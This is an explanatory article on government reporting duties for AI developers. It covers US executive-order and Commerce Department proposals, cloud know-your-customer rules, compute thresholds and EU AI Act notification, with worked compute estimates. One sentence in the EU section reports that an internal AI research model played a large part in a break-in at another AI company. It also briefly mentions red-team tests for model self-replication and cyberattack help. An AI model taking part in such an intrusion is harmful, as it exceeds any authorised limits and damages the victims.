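# Government Reporting Requirements for AI Developers

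## What reporting duties ask of AI companies, and why governments impose them

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give an authority or the public certain information by a deadline, with a penalty for failing to do so. Banks, airlines and drug makers have long had such duties. In the past few years, governments in the United States, the European Union, China and South Korea have extended them to AI. These duties fall mainly on developers, the companies that build models, and in some cases on deployers, the companies or people that put an AI system to use. The reports cover the computing power used to build a model, the dangers its developer has found in it, and what has gone wrong.

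A reporting duty leaves a company free to act, whereas a licence would make it wait for an official's approval and a ban would stop it from acting at all. A reporting duty also differs from voluntary disclosure, which a company may stop whenever it likes. In 2023 several leading developers promised the US government that they would report what their systems could and could not do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists that promise among the early steps towards reporting, but no statute required the companies to keep it.

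Some reporting duties come close to licensing because developers must file before they act. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), New York requires the largest developers to file a disclosure statement with its Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) in the state, and to renew it every two years.

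### What sets a report off, and who reads it

Scheduled reports are due at regular intervals. For example, California's largest developers send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks of internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including before release. Event-triggered reports are due within a set time after something happens. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of misbehaving AI agents, describes a California rule that gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

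Changes can also trigger a reporting duty. A large California developer that materially revises its safety framework, the document describing how it assesses and limits severe risks, must publish the new version and its reasons for the revision within 30 days. Developers must also keep some information ready in case officials request it. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

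*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that incident reports capture failures but not the ordinary operations that came before them. A regulator that receives only event-triggered reports therefore has no baseline for recognizing unusual events. Scheduled reports can supply some of that baseline if they are detailed enough.

Reporting duties also differ in who can read the reports. California's quarterly summaries are confidential, while the training data summary that EU law requires for general-purpose models is public. Outsiders can check a public document and hold the company to it, but the company will leave out anything that might help a rival or a hacker. A confidential report can include those details, but only the officials who receive it can check it and hold the company to it.

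*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, sorts the reporting requirements on companies into four groups: notice before a very large training run, information about physical and computer security, reports on large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and the results of safety tests. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compared existing forms for reporting incidents and found that they all call for a timeline but differ in how they treat causes. The European Commission's form starts with what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a final report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, have frameworks that sort causes into detailed categories from the start. The drawback of demanding more detail early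 is that a company two days into an incident may not know how many users it has harmed or whether it can undo the damage.

### Training compute and the question of who must report

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer runs a huge quantity of text or other data through it and gradually adjusts the parameters so that its predictions improve. Each addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number performed during training is the model's training compute. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures how fast the hardware performs these operations.

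Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate the output of one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training. It performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. To reach 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need roughly 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. Reaching 10^26 would take ten times as many. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs of that size every month.

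A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. California defines a "large frontier developer" as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and has annual revenue above $500 million. Rules with the same threshold can differ in strictness. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements, two of which would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence or monitoring for training above 10^25, the same threshold the EU uses.

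Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but regulating that directly is difficult because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, or even after releasing it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes. Compute can be known earlier, since a company has to budget for it before training starts. Compute is also correlated with ability. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in how a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls as training compute rises, and models with lower loss tend to be better at both useful and dangerous tasks.

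Heim and Koessler add that training compute is easy to calculate, that developers cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse, and that the cloud companies that rent out chips could in principle confirm it. Training compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and start-ups. On optimistic assumptions about rental prices, the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26.

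A compute threshold relies on compute predicting loss, loss predicting ability and ability predicting risk, and each prediction is imprecise. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether there is any amount of compute at which a model's risks change in kind. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy, but reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a threshold. They want it only as an "initial filter" that picks out the few models worth examining, with the examination rather than the FLOP count determining which safeguards a company needs. This seems a fair defence of using a threshold to trigger a duty to report, which burdens a company far less than a duty to hold a model back.

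This argument supports filtering more than it supports any particular number. Epoch AI estimates that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed threshold catches more and more models. The first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80, and more than 200 by 2030. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the European threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

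Meanwhile, two other ways of making models more capable have become more important, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026): reinforcement learning, which is further training in which a model improves through rewards, and extra computing when the model is used. None of the threshold regimes surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) imposes duties based on the computing used to run a model. The largest training run also does not reliably produce the best model. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any model before it but was not markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A fixed threshold can therefore cover ordinary models and still miss some of what makes others powerful.

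Regulators also have to take the compute figures companies report largely on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that no government has an independent technical means of checking that these figures are accurate or that a company has disclosed all its large runs. Outside estimates are rough. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 public models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that threshold. When developers gave too little detail, it estimated compute from test scores. On models with known compute, those estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2.

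### The reasons governments give

The case for reporting duties rests on developers knowing more than regulators. A regulator cannot find out for itself which systems a company runs internally, what they can do or what staff use them for. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a circular problem that results, in which officials may lack the power to demand the facts that would show the law applies. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues that, for most kinds of AI incident, only developers can see the early signs, and they have the least incentive to report them. The people who could judge how much harm might follow see nothing until it happens. If this is right, voluntary reporting will fail where governments most need it.

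Early warning gives governments time to prepare. Evidence that a model can find unknown flaws in software is much more useful to a cybersecurity agency before release than after an attack. Emergency planners also need warning, because they can rehearse only for accidents they can imagine. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. Defence planning was the legal basis for the American duty of 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industries that matter to national defence. Lawmakers also hope to use the evidence from reports to write better rules later.

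### A 2024 plan for who tells whom

Kolt and colleagues designed a reporting system around these reasons in April 2024, when the American executive order was six months old and the EU's AI Act was not yet in force. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, an AI developer. The AI Incident Database already held more than 2,000 reports of harm done by deployed systems, but it did not track dangers that developers foresaw or near misses, which are events that cause no incident but create a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Kolt and colleagues wanted reporting to make people aware of such risks, push developers towards safer practice, and show policymakers what they were regulating.

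Their plan divides the information according to who can use it.

| Recipient | What developers tell it | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Government | How models work and what they are for, current and coming training runs, test results, incidents and near misses, dangerous abilities, safeguards | Sets priorities, writes rules and standards, proposes further tests |
| Other developers | Test results, incidents and near misses, dangerous abilities, safeguards | Improve their own safeguards, risk policies and emergency plans |
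| Independent experts in universities and civil society | The same as other developers | Advise governments on what to collect, and advise developers and governments on the risks |

In cybersecurity, for instance, only the government would learn which cloud providers and data centres a developer uses for training. All three groups would learn if a model had discovered a new software vulnerability or if someone had stolen a model's parameters. In biology, only the government would receive the list of training data, while all three groups would receive the results of tests on whether a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. Sorting information this way is delicate. The paper acknowledges that those test results could help an attacker who obtained them. It also acknowledges that some information belongs in both categories, because a new technique for controlling a model's behaviour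 is both a safeguard and a commercial asset.

Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which would prevent free-riding and reward participation. To address companies' fear of embarrassment, the plan would remove names from the reports competitors see. In a voluntary version, developers would pay a deposit and get it back as they met their commitments. In a legal version, a safe harbour would protect companies from liability for what they report, and sanctions would punish negligent or deliberate misreporting.

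Reporting depends heavily on the government office that receives the information. The office needs enough security to protect the information, staff who understand it, the legal power to act on it, and independence from the companies. Kolt and colleagues call this combination a new "muscle" that governments would have to develop. The paper proposes a system without testing it, so it cannot show that officials would manage this or that developers would be frank.

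### "Trust but verify"

The fullest argument for reporting as a source of evidence comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, and asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for advice on guardrails. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by their working group (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), endorsed no particular law but recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

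The paper argues that companies can be trusted to know their models best, so the state should use that knowledge by requiring them to disclose what they do about risk. Verification has to come from independent evaluators and whistleblowers, both with legal protection, and from reports of harm after release. As evidence that companies disclose little voluntarily, the paper cites a 2024 index of major developers, in which the average score for openness was 34% on training data, 31% on measures against risk and 15% on effects after release. It also points to energy companies, which understood the climate effects of their products better than the public did and did not fully share what they knew. Some commenters on the draft found that comparison unfair, since AI companies already publish safety reports and risk policies that tobacco and oil companies never offered.

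Bommasani and colleagues advised the state to begin with a short, tightly defined list of reportable harms and to widen it as reports came in, because overly broad lists in other fields had produced so many unhelpful reports that the useful ones were hard to find. This advice is in tension with their first argument for incident reporting, that it reveals harms nobody had thought to list. To address this, they proposed reviewing the criteria often and combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, who may notice what the list leaves out. To decide what a law covers, they would use training compute at most as a first filter, alongside measures of a model's risks and reach. They also warned against letting companies decide alone whether a law covers them, because many had apparently concluded that an earlier AI rule in New York did not apply to them.

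California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Such laws should ease what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Reports let governments act early with modest downsides, provided that someone learns from them and changes the rules.

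Companies object that collecting and filing the information is costly and that trade secrets may leak to competitors or attackers. Advocates of stronger regulation fear that a company could comply by disclosing a risk and then carry on as before, which some scholars call "transparency washing." Kolt and colleagues concede that a reporting duty might even reduce safety if developers test less because they must disclose the results. Reports also do no good if the government lacks the capacity to review them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing the US cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident reports will cost billions of dollars over ten years, and several people who commented on their draft doubted that California had the technical staff for AI.

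## The United States, 2023 to 2025: quarterly reports on training runs and computing clusters

The United States made the first attempt at regular reporting on AI compute. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training the largest models and from owners of the largest computing clusters. The department sent out one survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports that September. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final, so no company had to file a quarterly report under it.

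### A law from the Korean War

A federal agency usually needs authority from Congress before it can impose a duty on companies. Congress had passed no law on reporting by AI developers, so the administration turned to the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand information, reports and records from any person, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. The power expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out these studies and also runs export controls.

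Before 2023, officials had used Section 705 mainly for one-off studies, as Bullock explains in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). For each, they questioned the companies in an industry and wrote a long assessment. One such study, in 1994, was about artificial intelligence. Over the years, Congress had also widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security, energy production, space and critical infrastructure protection.

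When it published the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, the department argued that chatbots and their successors were a defence matter. It said that makers of aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products, so the government needed to know how many American companies could produce the most capable models and whether it should stimulate more development. The government also needed to know whether those models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could sabotage or steal them. The department added that hostile states or terrorists might use such models to develop weapons, and that defence planners should know which dangerous abilities developers had already found.

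Section 705 bars officials from publishing the information companies submit unless the president decides that keeping it secret would be contrary to the national defence. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), companies that failed to send a required notice could be forced to produce the information or be criminally prosecuted.

### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose two sets of duties. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one, had to keep the government informed about three things:

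- training under way or planned, and the physical and cyber protections around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned parameters, which anyone who steals them can run), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

The government's standards agency, NIST, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

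The second set of duties applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, a group of machines linked to work on one task. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. This would have shown officials who could train a frontier model, including companies that had announced no plans to do so.

A dual-use foundation model was, roughly, a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model with safeguards against misuse still counted. Nobody can apply such a definition before a model exists, so the order set provisional computing thresholds and told the department to revise them regularly. The duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23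 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Biological models are usually much smaller than general-purpose language models, so the higher threshold would have missed nearly all of them.

### The pilot survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It announced the permanent system on 9 September and gave the public until 11 October to comment.

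The draft covered "U.S. persons", which included citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and organisations formed under American law, including universities and research centres, along with their foreign branches. It required them to notify BIS if they were doing either of two things or planned to within six months: carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster above a set speed. The draft left biological models to a separate survey.

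Notices were due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and each covered plans for the next six months. Because these periods overlapped, BIS would normally have heard of a planned run twice. For example, a developer planning to start training on 1 September would have listed the run in April and again in July.

The notice could be brief. BIS would reply with detailed questions, though the draft set no deadline for sending them. The company would then have 30 days to answer. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it, and another 14 each time it was still incomplete. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days to respond, though it could ask for more time.

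The draft required questions on the order's three subjects but stated that the questions "may not be limited to" them. It also added a fourth subject, covering other information about safety and reliability or about risks to national security. The department attributed all four to the order, but the order contains only the first three. The draft's wording would have let BIS ask almost anything about a large model and change its questions as the technology changed.

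A company that had reported once and had nothing further to declare would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. After that, it could have stopped until it had something new to declare. Companies that had answered the January survey would have had to report only additions and changes.

The department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the reports would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter.

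### How many chips make a reportable cluster

The draft kept the order's speed threshold for clusters but changed the tests around it.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed for AI training | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Network linking the machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
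| Location | A single data centre | No such condition |

Sparsity is a hardware shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Chip makers often advertise speeds that assume it, which can double the advertised figure, so excluding it roughly doubled the number of chips a company could own before it had to report. The faster network requirement also narrowed the rule. Dropping the single-site condition widened it, since a company could no longer avoid reporting by spreading one cluster over neighbouring buildings.

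The number of chips follows from dividing 10^20 by the peak speed of one chip. For Nvidia's A100, at 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, that gives about 320,000 chips. Nvidia rates its successor, the H100, at about 989 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers without sparsity:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

The newer B200, at about 2,250 trillion, lowers the figure to roughly 44,000. All these speeds assume 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 and B200 run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which developers also use in training, and the draft did not specify which precision to count. An owner of 60,000 H100s would have been below the threshold at 16-bit speeds but above it at 8-bit speeds.

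A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training runs do not reach peak speed, and at 40% of peak the same run would take about 29 days. A company could also train a reportable model in about three months on a cluster a third of that size, and would then have had to report only the training run. At least one site had passed the cluster threshold by the end of 2025, since Lee's estimate that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized runs a month implies a sustained speed of about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

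### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The quarterly notice requirement would not have applied to a foreign company that rents American chips over the internet, because such a company is not a U.S. person. Biden's order addressed this gap separately by telling the department to make cloud companies report on their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the resulting proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024, three days after the pilot survey.

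Under the order's instructions, an American cloud company would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run whenever a foreign person used its service to train a large model with abilities that could help in cyberattacks. Foreign firms that resell American cloud services would have to report such customers to the American company, which would pass the information on. Until the department set its own test, a model counted only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the customer used a cluster that met the order's definition. Under the developers' rule, either a large run or a large cluster was enough.

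The proposal also carried out an older order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Cloud companies would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements*, 2024). This made the proposal far broader than a rule about frontier AI, since most foreign customers of cloud companies don't train large models. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about the effects on users' privacy, a wide range of businesses and national security.

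### What companies and advocates told the department

Most of the industry's comments on the quarterly rule concerned its frequency, cost and security rather than the idea of reporting. Two trade associations, SIIA (2024) for the software and information industry and CCIA (2024) for computer and internet companies, asked for reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) asked for annual ones. All three called the estimate of 333 hours too low. The Chamber said a company would have to involve the people who run its computing infrastructure, build and test its models, and forecast customers' demand for computing, as well as the lawyers for each group.

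None of the three offered its own estimate. The cost objection looks weak, because even at ten times the official estimate, the work would occupy about two full-time employees at companies whose final training run at this scale costs tens of millions of dollars. SIIA's worry about start-ups is also hard to reconcile with a threshold that, by the department's account, exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

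The complaints about vague drafting were better founded. CCIA and the Chamber asked whether a company must keep describing a cluster it had already reported. CCIA proposed that the company only have to confirm that the cluster was still running. SIIA and CCIA wanted a common method for counting training compute, an issue the European Union later had to address in its own rules. The draft counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, and it defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. But it did not specify whether a developer should add up the compute from successive runs on the same model.

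Both associations also objected to reporting by email. SIIA warned that if a company sent an encrypted attachment and then the password in a second message, anyone who broke into the inbox would get both. The draft required email only for the notices and left the format of the detailed answers to later instructions, but the objection is serious when those answers describe how a company guards its model weights. The industry groups also wanted an explicit promise that nobody could obtain the reports through a freedom-of-information request.

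Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also commented, and neither opposed mandatory reporting as such. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports every six months, more time to answer, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the reported information. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security.

Groups worried about AI risk wanted companies to report unplanned developments without waiting for the next quarterly notice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a California nonprofit, found the quarterly schedule generally appropriate but pointed out that a developer might decide on a large run just after filing. If it made the decision on 20 July and started on 1 August, BIS would first learn of the run on 15 October, when it might have been going for more than ten weeks. A developer might even time a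 risky run to take advantage of this delay. MIRI wanted prompt notice of such changes, for example within one business week, and more frequent scheduled reports if training runs became shorter. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, made a similar request for reports outside the schedule. Such reports would address the timing problem better than more frequent routine filings would.

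MIRI also supplied pages of questions for BIS to ask. It wanted an inventory of the chips in each cluster, the cluster's power use and electricity contracts, and details of large customers, including some below the threshold who might be splitting up their work to avoid it. It also wanted owners to explain how they could shut a cluster down in an emergency, citing a fire at a French data centre where cutting the electricity took three hours. SIIA, by contrast, feared that BIS would collect more than it could use and that the volume would make the information less valuable.

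Other supporters wanted BIS to hear from people besides the companies. IAPS proposed a voluntary channel for employees and outsiders, and rules for sharing safety information with other bodies that could use it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked for a confidential channel for workers and a registry of chips (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). Either channel would have given officials some way to check what companies told them, which the draft lacked.

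*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that a compute threshold could miss capable models while burdening open-source projects. MIRI agreed that a threshold could miss capable models but thought compute was the best measure available. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about an eighth as many in two years, well below the threshold. MIRI therefore wanted BIS to revise the threshold regularly, using what it learned from the reports.

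### Whether the Act allowed standing reports

The sharpest opposition came from outside the AI industry. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked the department to withdraw the rule. It argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency power, that AI was not an emergency, and that the administration was using the Act to create reporting duties with no end date. Several prominent Republicans had made similar criticisms since Biden signed the order. President George H. W. Bush had raised a related concern in 1992 when he signed a renewal of the Act, objecting that using Section 705 to survey industry in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of Americans who own and work in businesses.

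Bullock considered the legal argument weak. Nothing in the Act limits Section 705 to a single survey, and the Act's definition of national defence extends well beyond weapons. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Bullock conceded that critics could reasonably call using the Act to require these reports bad policy.

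Bullock's reading of the wording seems right, since a power to require reports has no obvious time limit. But the same reading would let a president demand continuing reports from almost any industry with some connection to infrastructure or energy, which is close to what the critics feared. Because the department never finalised the rule, no court had to decide whether it was lawful.

The legal basis affected how long the reporting duty could last, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order in a day, while repealing a statute takes a vote of Congress. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, which Congress did not do. Bullock predicted in October 2024 that the reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration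 chose to scrap them.

### After the revocation

President Trump rescinded Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the instruction to collect reports on models and clusters, which had been the main reason for the proposed rule. The Defense Production Act did not change. The federal government returned to the subject in 2026 with an order that relies on voluntary oversight.

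It is unclear whether the department ever formally withdrew the quarterly rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI laws, lists it as proposed, but the entry is based on a text collected in November 2024, two months before the revocation. The cloud proposal also stalled. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal. Its identity-check requirement had a separate basis in Trump's own 2021 order.

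The pilot survey is therefore the only known round of reporting under Biden's order, and little about it is public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which announced the proposed rule, mentions the survey but gives no findings or number of respondents. SIIA's comments suggest that BIS asked for scores on standard performance tests, and asked about pauses in developing or releasing a model and the role of outside evaluators in deployment decisions. SIIA thought the last two topics reflected a misunderstanding, since companies more often add safeguards than stop work, and outside evaluators rarely decide whether a model is fit for release.

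Section 705 keeps the survey answers confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether the survey told the government anything new. To support its statement that virtually no model in use exceeded the threshold, the department cited Epoch AI's public list of large models rather than its own survey. The first model to exceed the threshold, Grok-3, came out less than a month after Trump revoked the order.

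## The European Union: notice of large training runs and model documentation

Unlike the American duty of 2023, the European Union's reporting duties rest on a statute, the AI Act of 2024. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 to any company that supplies such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Companies outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it.

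The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply. A July 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

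The duties come in two tiers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, regardless of training compute. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, developers must also notify the Commission and take on safety duties. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its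 enforcement on them.

### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, has such capabilities. When the European Commission first explained this figure, it estimated that such training cost tens of millions and that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

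The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The Act's criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

*Article 52* gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the 10^25 threshold or they learn that it will. Because companies reserve chips long before training, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main run starts. Tying the report to an event largely closes the gap that MIRI found in the American draft, since a developer that decided on a large run on 20 July would have to report it by 3 August. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring its compute, since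 later training can push the model over it.

The notice can be very short. It should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the developer made the estimate. It need not include information about computing clusters or the security of the model's weights, both of which the American survey system would have covered.

A developer can use the notice to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast test results, along with details such as the model's size, design and training data. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk, because it considers that a model needing safeguards still poses systemic risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end if it accepts the argument, but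 the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, giving new reasons.

It is less clear when these rules cover a model that a company never releases. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market and excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. But the Commission treats a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service for others, or for work that affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that in-house models are exempt. The question became pressing after an internal OpenAI research model played a large part in a break-in at another AI company in July 2026.

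### Two ways to estimate training compute

The Commission lets developers choose their method and describes two. A developer that knows what hardware it used can calculate

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieved. Suppose a company runs 10,000 Nvidia H100s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, at 40% of their peak speed:

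10,000 × 2,592,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

This run would just cross the threshold. The Commission's examples are all much smaller. In one, training a language model took 370,000 H100-hours at 50% of peak speed, or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The other method starts from the size of the model and the amount of data. For many language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens:

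6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 floating-point operations. The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so using their total parameter count would give far too high a figure.

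Operations count equally at any numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. The estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. A company could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith and send no notice, even if the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

### What goes into the total

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. This includes fine-tuning and any other training by the same developer, because the Commission treats everything after the start of the main run as part of a single model's lifecycle. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data written by an AI model), unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate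 all 100.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic text that the developer later discards can push a model over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Some of those tokens came from an older model with 200 billion parameters. That model generated 5 trillion tokens, and the developer kept a tenth of them. Generating each token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so generating all 5 trillion took 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. If the developer counted only the text it kept, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

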